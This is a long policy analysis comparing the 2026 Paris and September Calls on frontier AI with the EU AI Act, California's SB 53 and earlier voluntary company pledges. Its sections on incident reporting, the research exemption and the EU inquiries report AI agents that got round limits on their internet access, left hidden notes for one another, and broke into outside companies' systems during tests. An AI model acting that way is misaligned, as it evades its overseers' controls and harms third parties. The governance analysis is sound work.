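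California's law comes closest to the wording of the September Call, in which leaders asked companies to write protocols that include "mandatory" tests. Large developers in California have to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't follow it. The state can therefore enforce commitments that would otherwise bind only a company's staff, which might lead cautious lawyers to promise less in the framework. A company can still change its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

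### Outside evaluation

The duty to hire outside evaluators comes from the code, not the AI Act itself. The code's signatories must have independent experts assess a systemic-risk model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. These exceptions are narrower than the Paris Call's "where appropriate". The code also lists what evaluators need, including enough time and access to versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

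The Commission has a stronger power. It can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's documents aren't enough or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and it can fine a developer that refuses. So in the EU, the Commission can settle a dispute about what counts as "sufficient access", subject to the courts.

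Under California's SB 53, a developer only has to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, and one that used none can comply by saying so. That disclosure may embarrass a firm that has publicly promised outside evaluation, which is one way the Paris Call and SB 53 could reinforce each other.

The White House has tried to get outside scrutiny without legislation. In its "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", leading developers promised internal controls, a team to run them, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the team and review the auditor's findings, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Cato likes that companies can pick an auditor without a government licence, which it sees as a way to avoid the usual problems of state licensing. It thinks the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that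 broke its promises, but complains that the document leaves unclear when and how the government may step in. Companies may also prefer an auditor who asks fewer questions. That would be a problem even with a good enforcement agency, because the agency would depend on the auditor to find the breach.

According to Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA*, researchers say they cannot audit a system properly without deep, unrestricted access, while companies say too much openness would expose vulnerabilities and sensitive data. The companies' concern about publication is reasonable, but giving confidential access to a regulator or a vetted expert would address much of it.

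### Incident reports

Developers of systemic-risk models must report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay, under Article 55 of the AI Act. As LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, the duty depends on how one defines a serious incident, and the scope of that definition is uncertain. In the Act, such an incident has to lead to one of these:

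- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

It is unclear whether the July attack on Hugging Face falls under the reporting duty. Nobody was hurt, and stolen credentials are not obviously "serious harm to property". If the attack exposed personal data, it might count as a breach of fundamental rights. LawAI recommends interpreting the duty in light of its purpose, which is to keep regulators informed. It also recommends giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. Both recommendations seem right, because regulators who are told only about deaths and blackouts will learn of problems too late.

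The code addresses part of the problem by setting deadlines and adding serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents signatories must report. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death, and fifteen for the remaining kinds of harm. These periods begin when the company becomes aware of the model's role, so a company that monitors its models badly may never have to report. Anthropic discovered in late July that one of its models had attacked a real company in April, so a five-day deadline would have started about three months after the attack.

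SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days of discovering it. Most kinds of incident require death, injury or a realised catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents found a way round the limits on their internet access and left one another notes on an internal server. A prosecutor could call that deception, while OpenAI could reply that the agents were pursuing a task and were not trying to deceive anyone.

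The Paris Call goes further than these laws by including "precursor signals", but a developer that doesn't disclose such a signal breaks neither the Act, as usually interpreted, nor the promise it made in Paris.

Under the EU and Californian duties, developers report to public authorities. Neither duty requires a developer to warn the organisation its model broke into, and the declarations contain no such requirement either.

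### Shutdown, liability and whistleblowers

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required shutdown mechanisms like those in the Paris Call. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and legislators left the requirement out of SB 53. The AI Act requires a stop button or something similar for systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring or medical devices, but not for general-purpose models as such.

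The Commission's power to order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market has more force than a voluntary switch. But it applies to models on sale, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. The developers' promise in Paris therefore covers a situation that the legislation mostly doesn't. According to Diario Huarpe, the promise leaves two problems unsolved: no international authority can order a suspension, and nobody has worked out how to stop a system that runs on many servers at once.

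EU governments will soon have done part of what the Paris signatories thought necessary on liability. A revised product liability directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need another legal basis. The directive also only partly addresses the signatories' concern about large-scale, cross-border damage.

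Existing laws protect whistleblowers more firmly than the Paris wording does. EU law has long prohibited retaliation against people who report certain breaches, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of its own rules. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Paris wording covers more people, however, since it includes "others" besides employees.

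### What a breach would cost

Neither declaration sets a penalty. Libnanews noted that the French presidency's communiqué on the Paris Call did not specify any sanctions either. By contrast, the AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

- A firm with €50 billion in turnover faces at most €1.5 billion, because 3% of its turnover is more than €15 million.
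- A firm with €200 million in turnover faces at most €15 million. Three per cent would be only €6 million, so the fixed amount applies, and it equals 7.5% of turnover.

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the firm, the larger the maximum fine as a share of its turnover. The previous-year rule favours companies that are growing fast. If turnover rises from €10 billion to €50 billion in a year, a fine in the second year cannot exceed €300 million, or 0.6% of current turnover. Within these limits, the Commission has to set a fine in proportion to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

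American penalties are tiny by comparison. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.002% of turnover for a company with $50 billion, and the state would have to prove about 1,500 separate violations to reach $1.5 billion. Korea's maximum fine is worth at most a few weeks of an engineer's salary. These laws put pressure on large developers mostly through publicity and the risk that a false statement to a regulator leads to other lawsuits. In the EU, losing access to the market could cost a company more than the fine.

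### Where no law goes as far

Besides shutdown mechanisms and early warning signs, the signatories asked for several things that no law requires:

- **A public repository of comparable results.** Californian developers publish summaries of their assessments, and signatories of the EU code publish some of theirs, but each company can still use its own tests and format.
- **Sharing incident reports among countries.** A report to the AI Office helps European officials. It does not automatically reach Kenya or Singapore.
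- **Access to evaluation for countries in all regions.** Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento have not given anyone else a right to their experts.
- **An international institution that convenes states when a model crosses a capability threshold.** The thresholds in these laws measure how much computing a developer used, and crossing one creates duties for the developer alone.

Most of these require governments to cooperate, which no country can legislate for on its own. EU law generally already required more of companies than the signatories asked. The signatories had little law to build on when they asked something of one another, and they mostly agreed to explore options.

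### Which signatories have a law of their own

The 20 countries on the September launch list fall into four groups:

- **Under the EU Act:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain.
- **Due to adopt it:** Iceland and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area. They need a joint decision with the EU and national legislation before the Act applies on their territory.
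- **With a law of its own:** Kazakhstan, whose general AI law took effect in January 2026. It isn't aimed at frontier developers in particular.
- **With no known law on frontier developers:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

Six governments certainly signed the Paris Call. Finland, France and the Netherlands are subject to the Act, Norway is due to adopt it, and Bahrain and Canada have no such law. Three more governments are named only on the Dutch list. Japan has a 2025 law that promotes AI and sets no penalties for developers, while Britain and Sierra Leone do not appear to have a law on frontier models.

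Canada is the most awkward case. It signed both declarations, but an earlier AI bill lapsed in January 2025 and Parliament has not passed a replacement. When reporters asked the AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether Canada was leading internationally, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules on chatbots, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). He also cited $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. Neither the chatbot rules nor the funding requires frontier developers to test models or report accidents, though both may be worthwhile. Florian Martin-Bariteau, the Ottawa law professor who wanted regulators to follow up the Paris Call, told Global News that Prime Minister Mark Carney "doesn't seem to like actual regulators".

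Because Canada has no compulsory standard for frontier models, the Paris promise of strict compliance with national standards currently adds little on Canadian territory.

France, Finland and the Netherlands made that promise in Paris, but for frontier models, keeping it depends mostly on the European Commission, which didn't sign. Under the EU's AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models.

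### Enforcing the laws that exist

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks governments should use existing laws before negotiating new ones. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the September Call's aim but warned that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, according to the Swiss financial site cash.ch. He thinks politicians misunderstand the problem when they talk about losing control of a technology, because they are losing control of the companies that make it.

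Spielkamp argued that the EU and the American government could hold the leading developers to account today if they consistently enforced European legislation and existing laws against computer attacks, and made developers liable. He said the irresponsible behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

Treaties can take years to negotiate and ratify. The Council of Europe's members and partners began negotiating their AI convention in 2022, and in early 2026 it still had too few ratifications to take effect. The European Commission, by contrast, already has staff, a statute and the power to impose fines.

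His penalties are less realistic. A fine under the AI Act can exceed €1 billion only if the company's turnover is above about €33 billion, and the Act does not provide for prison. Anti-hacking laws do, but the main American statute and the EU's directive on attacks against information systems generally apply only when access was intentional. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's staff thought their tests had no internet connection. Prosecutors might do better against a company that let such tests continue after it knew what its models were doing, though they would still have to show that a particular person knew.

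### The research exemption

The Commission also thinks existing law can deal with rogue AI agents, at least once they escape the test environment. The AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing, which would exclude much of what happened in July. A Commission official replied in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

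The official's reading makes practical sense. The research exemption presumably exists so that scientists can experiment without paperwork, and an attack on someone else's servers goes beyond experimenting. Article 55 also supports this reading because it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale.

The text fits less well, because the exemption ends when a developer puts a model on the market, and breaking out of a test does not obviously do that. Legislators did exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but they defined it as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data on a system's intended use, which hardly describes an accidental break-in. The Council of Europe's convention is clearer. It also exempts research on unreleased systems, except where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule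 of law.

The Commission may have a safer argument about models that were already on sale. If Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 4.7 in the EU when the model attacked a real company during a test, its lawyers could not easily argue that the test came before release. The Commission could also treat the incidents as evidence about a company's whole risk assessment system, which also covers its released models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported a similar view from people familiar with the matter, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

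The incidents that the two companies disclosed in July happened before the Commission gained its power to fine on 2 August 2026. The duties themselves were already in force for new models, but the companies could also argue that the Commission may not fine them for breaches before that date. That defence would not cover any incomplete or misleading answers they later gave to the Commission's questions, which would be a separate offence under the Act.

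### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for digital technology, called a meeting of the Commission's scientific advisers on 9 October. According to Punto Informatico, she referred to incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent evaluators. On the experts' advice, the AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bengio, whose organisation signed the Paris Call, is one of the advisers.

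Formally, this was only a request for information, though the Italian site called it an investigation. The Commission sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings as early as December, with a possible delay until January. A Commission spokesperson publicly confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

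If the Commission opens a case in December, almost five months will have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. A decision could take much longer. The Commission took two years, from December 2023 to December 2025, to fine X under the EU's separate law on online platforms. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably also go to the EU's courts, given the dispute over the exemption. It could add to tensions with Washington, where Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

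That is slow, but it supports most of AlgorithmWatch's argument. Two of the companies that signed the Paris Call had to answer detailed questions about their test environments because the Commission can fine a company that gives it misleading information, a power the declarations give no one. The argument is weaker outside the EU, since Bahrain and Kenya have no comparable law to enforce and the Commission has no duty to act for them. It would also be weaker if the courts read the research exemption broadly, because the EU would then have to amend its Act before it could deal with the next escape from a test.

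## How well earlier AI pledges were kept

AI companies and governments made several rounds of voluntary promises before the declarations of 2026, and enough time has passed to check most of them. Almost none had an official inspector, and the checking was left to academics, campaigners and journalists, who relied mostly on documents that the companies chose to publish. So it is easier to find out whether a company released a report than whether it guarded its models properly.

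### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of flaws, protect model weights from theft, label AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments had no deadline, but the companies said they would start at once and continue until regulations covered the same subjects.

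A year later, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies what they had done, for *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). The replies showed more red-teaming and watermarking, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who reviewed the answers, said it was unclear whether the companies would have done the same anyway.

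Bommasani then worked on a more thorough check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

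The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, at 92 per cent. That figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically, but the eight that do averaged 84 per cent, still the best result.

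The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none met all three indicators, so the average cannot be higher than 21 per cent. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because companies had promised to protect them, not to publish how, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes child exploitation harder to detect. The researchers doubted whether commitments as vague as "advancing privacy" meant anything.

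These scores are now dated, and nobody seems to have repeated the exercise. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies' commitments were never cancelled. In 2026, Trump agreed a similar voluntary accord with AI companies. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 version, said then that its drafters had known pledges alone would not be enough (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*).

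### The Seoul deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later, are easier to judge because they had a deadline. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them, and make it possible to assess whether a model had crossed one.

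METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, shows that 11 of the 20 signatory companies had published a framework, though xAI's was a draft. Ten of the 11 were among the first 16 signatories. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline and found that ten of the 16 had not fully kept the promise. It gave six companies an F, and no company scored above a B-.

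The total then grew little. Nvidia published a framework later in 2025, bringing it to 12, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other eight companies were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for on-device AI, but METR counted neither as a full framework. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral nevertheless signed the Paris Call that November.

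The pledge probably led some companies to publish frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had them before the Seoul summit, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that more than half of the 12 companies announced theirs in 2025, around or after the deadline. The pledge seems to have made no difference in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) noted that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025. Neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, which had not signed.

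The frameworks that companies published also scored poorly when assessed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 and Cohere lowest at 8. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the strictness of the criteria doesn't fully explain the low scores.

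The most relevant result is that every company scored below 25 per cent on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. The companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. At Seoul they had agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a threshold had been crossed, so most of those that met the deadline probably still fell short of the promise. All six authors did the work at SaferAI, which later signed the Paris Call, and they published their reasoning for each score.

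Governments did worse with their own promise. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds and to work on proposals over the following months. They had not set any thresholds when the September Call appeared in 2026.

### Late and missing safety reports

The companies at Seoul also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but did not say how soon after a release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental", although anyone could use the model for free. Google published a six-page report about three weeks after the release, a 17-page version on 28 April,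 and a longer one in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called Google DeepMind's delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025). Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers had examined the model.

Google had a reasonable argument that it had kept to the wording of its pledge, which set no deadline. But a safety report is meant to let people judge a model before they rely on it, and for the first three weeks they could not. To fix this, the lawmakers asked for deployment to be defined as the moment the public gets access and for reports to be published on a fixed timetable. Google's position was weaker under its White House commitment, which covered all major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Fortune (2025) thought Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified, because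 Google had said the model led common benchmarks.

That spring, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Its other models did beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, and the Seoul definition covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. OpenAI could therefore exempt a widely used model even under a fairly clear definition, which the Paris Call lacks.

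### Government testing and the Hiroshima reports

At Bletchley in November 2023, several governments and most of the leading Western developers agreed that governments should help test frontier models before and after release. The British chair's short statement recording this set no deadline and did not specify which models it covered. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model before release.

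Google had been the early exception, but it gave the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model publicly, TIME reported. Google had earlier declined to say whether the institute had been involved. Google DeepMind (2025) announced closer research with the institute that December, but joint research is not the same as giving the institute each new model before release.

Anthropic and OpenAI now give government testers access that ordinary customers do not have, so this promise has been kept better than it appeared to be in early 2024. But no public list shows which models governments tested before release, so nobody can calculate what share were tested. Companies can also choose when to cooperate, and they have the most reason to refuse when they are in a hurry.

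Unlike the White House commitments, the G7's 11-part Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023 was not signed by individual companies, and for more than a year nobody could say who was following it. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a voluntary reporting scheme in which developers answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk. The first reports were due that April, and 13 companies had said in advance that they would take part. By the time the OECD analysed the results later that year, 20 organisations had submitted reports.

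That is a respectable start for a voluntary scheme, and the common questions make the answers easier to compare than a dozen separate frameworks. However, the OECD doesn't verify the answers it publishes, so a reader can learn that a company says it tests for dangerous capabilities but not whether the tests are any good.

### Promises to stop

The companies' strongest commitment in the Seoul text was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. METR found in December 2025 that eight of the 12 published frameworks included conditions for halting development, and nine included conditions for halting a release.

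Anthropic's was the best known. Since September 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had implied that the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. It dropped that on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- **Its tests could not settle the question.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. That did not prove the risk was high, and by the time a long laboratory trial ended, newer models were available.
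- **It could not meet the later standards alone.** The strictest level of security against theft by hostile states is not currently possible, according to the research organisation RAND, and would probably need help from national security agencies.
- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade others to take similar measures, but US politics had turned towards competition and growth.

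An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised a public report on overall risk every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but later accepted it because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because a footnote let it lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. But they warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic would mostly be "grading its own homework".

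Their defence is fair when applied to Anthropic's policy, but it doesn't cover the Seoul promise. The Seoul text lets companies change their *approach* if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did at length. It contains no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. Anthropic had therefore promised two governments something firmer than its current policy, and it does not seem to have withdrawn that promise. Anthropic says it has revised the policy three more times, most recently in May 2026.

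Two other companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, changed their commitments without explaining why. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's commitments and found that, between February and August 2025, the company replaced "would" with "may" in several of them and removed a promise to let outsiders test its safeguards. In its 2025 revision, Google DeepMind dropped a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. If every developer judges its own risk by comparison with the others, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

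In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Anthropic still got the best overall grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for slower AI development, so one might discount its grades a little, but the changes in the companies' own documents are public.

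### Whether checkable promises did better

On the whole, companies kept publicly checkable promises more often than other promises, as would be expected if outside scrutiny is what makes them keep their word.

| Promise | Can outsiders check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report a model's capabilities (White House) | Yes | 16 of 16 companies |
| Say what a model should not be used for (White House) | Yes | 15 of 16 |
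| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Yes | 11 of 20 around the deadline, 12 by December 2025 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws (White House) | Yes | Average score of 34% |
| Set shared risk thresholds (governments at Seoul) | Yes | None set |
| Share safety information with government (White House) | Partly | 2 of 16 |
| Protect model weights (White House) | Hardly | Average score of 17% |
| Halt development if risks are too high (Seoul) | Hardly | 8 of 12 frameworks had such a clause; 4 of those 8 companies later counted as having weakened their pledge |

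The result in the last row is worse than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute graded only four of the eight companies whose frameworks had such a clause and found that all four had retreated. Nobody seems to have checked the other four (G42, Magic, Microsoft and Nvidia) in the same way.

The two failures near the middle of the table suggest that a pledge can be easy to check and still not be kept. Anyone can see whether a company offers a public reward for finding flaws, yet half the companies scored nothing on it. The effect on a company's business probably matters as much as ease of checking. Describing what a model can do is also advertising, so a company would do it without a pledge, whereas a company that halted development could lose its place in the market.

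The comparison is also partly circular because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, so any promise that a company can keep in private was bound to score badly. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero for weight security may in fact protect their weights very well. Nearly all this evidence has the same problem, because the companies decide what outsiders see.

There is also no proper comparison group. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the leading developers, averaged 74 per cent on the White House commitments, while the other companies averaged 41 per cent. But Forum members were also the richest developers and under the most scrutiny, so they might have scored well without signing anything. The five Chinese companies are the closest thing to a control group, but they are too few to support firm conclusions.

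With those cautions, the record suggests that the Paris Call's promise of a public repository is more likely to be kept than the promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate". The latter resembles earlier promises that companies softened or interpreted narrowly.

### Have voluntary standards already failed?

Florian Martin-Bariteau, the Ottawa law professor who had no objections to the Paris text, thinks this question is already settled. He told Global News that anyone who wants to know how well the industry's voluntary standards work can "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge", the British Columbia town where a shooter killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the year before, but decided that the case did not meet its own threshold for telling the police.

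The example is weaker evidence about pledges than it sounds, because companies had not promised at the White House or in Seoul to alert the police. It better shows what can go wrong when a company sets its own threshold and nobody outside reviews it. The retreat from pausing supports him more directly, since companies gave up that promise as their models became more capable, which is when it was supposed to matter. But his conclusion that such agreements "will never work" without regulators is too strong if publishing a framework counts as working.

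Defenders of pledges reply that they create habits which legislators can later make compulsory. Anthropic says that its policy and others like it helped to inform laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. Williams and Freund, who work outside the company, agree that such frameworks served as a foundation for regulation. The safety framework is the best case for testing this, because one can follow it from a company document to a statute:

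1. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September.
2. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and in May 2024 the Seoul signatories promised to do the same.
3. In July 2025 the EU's code of practice required its signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.
4. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, under which large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

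The law resembles the companies' safety frameworks too closely to be a coincidence, and even uses their concept of capability thresholds. When legislators voted, they could point to a dozen published frameworks, which made it hard for a developer to say that writing one was impractical.

It is less clear that the Seoul pledge was necessary. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, already required a safety protocol when a state senator introduced it in February 2024, three months before the summit. Legislators could have learned from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents without any promise to governments. The pledge probably spread the practice to companies such as Amazon and Meta, so that by 2025 most large developers already had what the law required.

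The Seoul companies promised to stop if they could not control the risk, but California's SB 53 does not require a developer to stop at any particular point. The law holds a developer to its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic now keeps a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for its legal duties. SB 53 did not prohibit the company from removing the pause commitment from its voluntary policy, which it did less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

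## What has followed from the 2026 declarations so far

By early December 2026, the September Call was almost eleven weeks old and the Paris Call less than four. Neither sets a deadline. The September Call's clearest effect so far is that the Paris signatories cited it among the efforts that prepared the way for their own. Britain has been the most active diplomatically since then, although it did not join the September Call at its launch and had announced its plans well before the Paris meeting.

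### The response at the United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the September Call on the day it came out. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes his post on X, in which he praised the two organisers and repeated their request that UN members explore a new institution. *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that he himself urged governments to do this. His post only describes what the Call asks for, though he presumably wants governments to consider a proposal he welcomed.

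The Call had little to do with his support, since five days earlier he had already named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. Only member states can create the institution, through a General Assembly resolution or a treaty.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on the same day as the Call. The brief covers AI safety and the risk that people lose control of AI, according to WAM, and Guterres asked experts at frontier labs and safety institutes to work with the panel. The panel must have written the brief before the Call was published, so it doesn't count as follow-through. Signatories could still use the panel's findings to decide when a model has crossed a capability threshold.

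The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly forum for governments, companies and others. The two bodies are the most obvious candidates for the "existing international mechanisms" that the September signatories want to build on. The UN scheduled the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027, so the forum has not yet had a regular session where it could take up the Call. A General Assembly resolution citing the Call would be much better evidence of progress than a statement welcoming it.

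Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reported on 26 November that the UN was urging countries to work towards a common framework for managing AI risks. Such an appeal does not start a negotiation, and Guterres had already called global cooperation "indispensable" before the leaders launched their text.

By now one could reasonably expect a named group of diplomats with a mandate to work on the idea, though it would be unfair to expect an institution. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Støre used as his comparison, took more than three and a half years to establish, from President Eisenhower's proposal to the General Assembly in December 1953 to the entry into force of its statute in July 1957.

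### From the Security Council to the Paris Call

The Security Council met on AI on 23 September at France's initiative. Karadeglija reported that day that the Council was due to hear from Yoshua Bengio and major AI companies. The meeting came two days after the September Call. Arranging a Council session with outside speakers takes longer than that, so France was almost certainly planning it before the Call.

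The Élysée version of the Paris signatories' text later listed both events among the efforts that "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". It is the only later international text known to cite the Call as a basis for action.

The citation shows that the Paris Call's drafters knew the earlier Call and wanted people to see their text as part of the same effort. It doesn't show that they would have written anything different without it, since the French presidency traced the Paris Call to the G7 discussions at Evian in June. As Stanciuc noted, the signing also fell on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, where AI was a main topic. That probably explains the date better than anything that happened in New York.

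### Britain's plan for the G20

Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, relayed a Politico report on 22 September that the British prime minister would use the presidency to seek a global AI agreement, with Britain as an honest broker. Burnham told Macron's meeting on 9 November that AI would be "at the top of the agenda", according to *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). That official account includes thanks to Macron for his work but does not mention Britain signing anything.

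Burnham gave details on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, with four guardrails that 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
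- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The September signatories asked for "trusted evaluation" in all regions. Britain was not among them at launch, but its offer is the closest known step towards providing such evaluation.

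The institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December. That is the nearest thing to a deadline in any of these processes. G20 leaders would agree the compact itself at their Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

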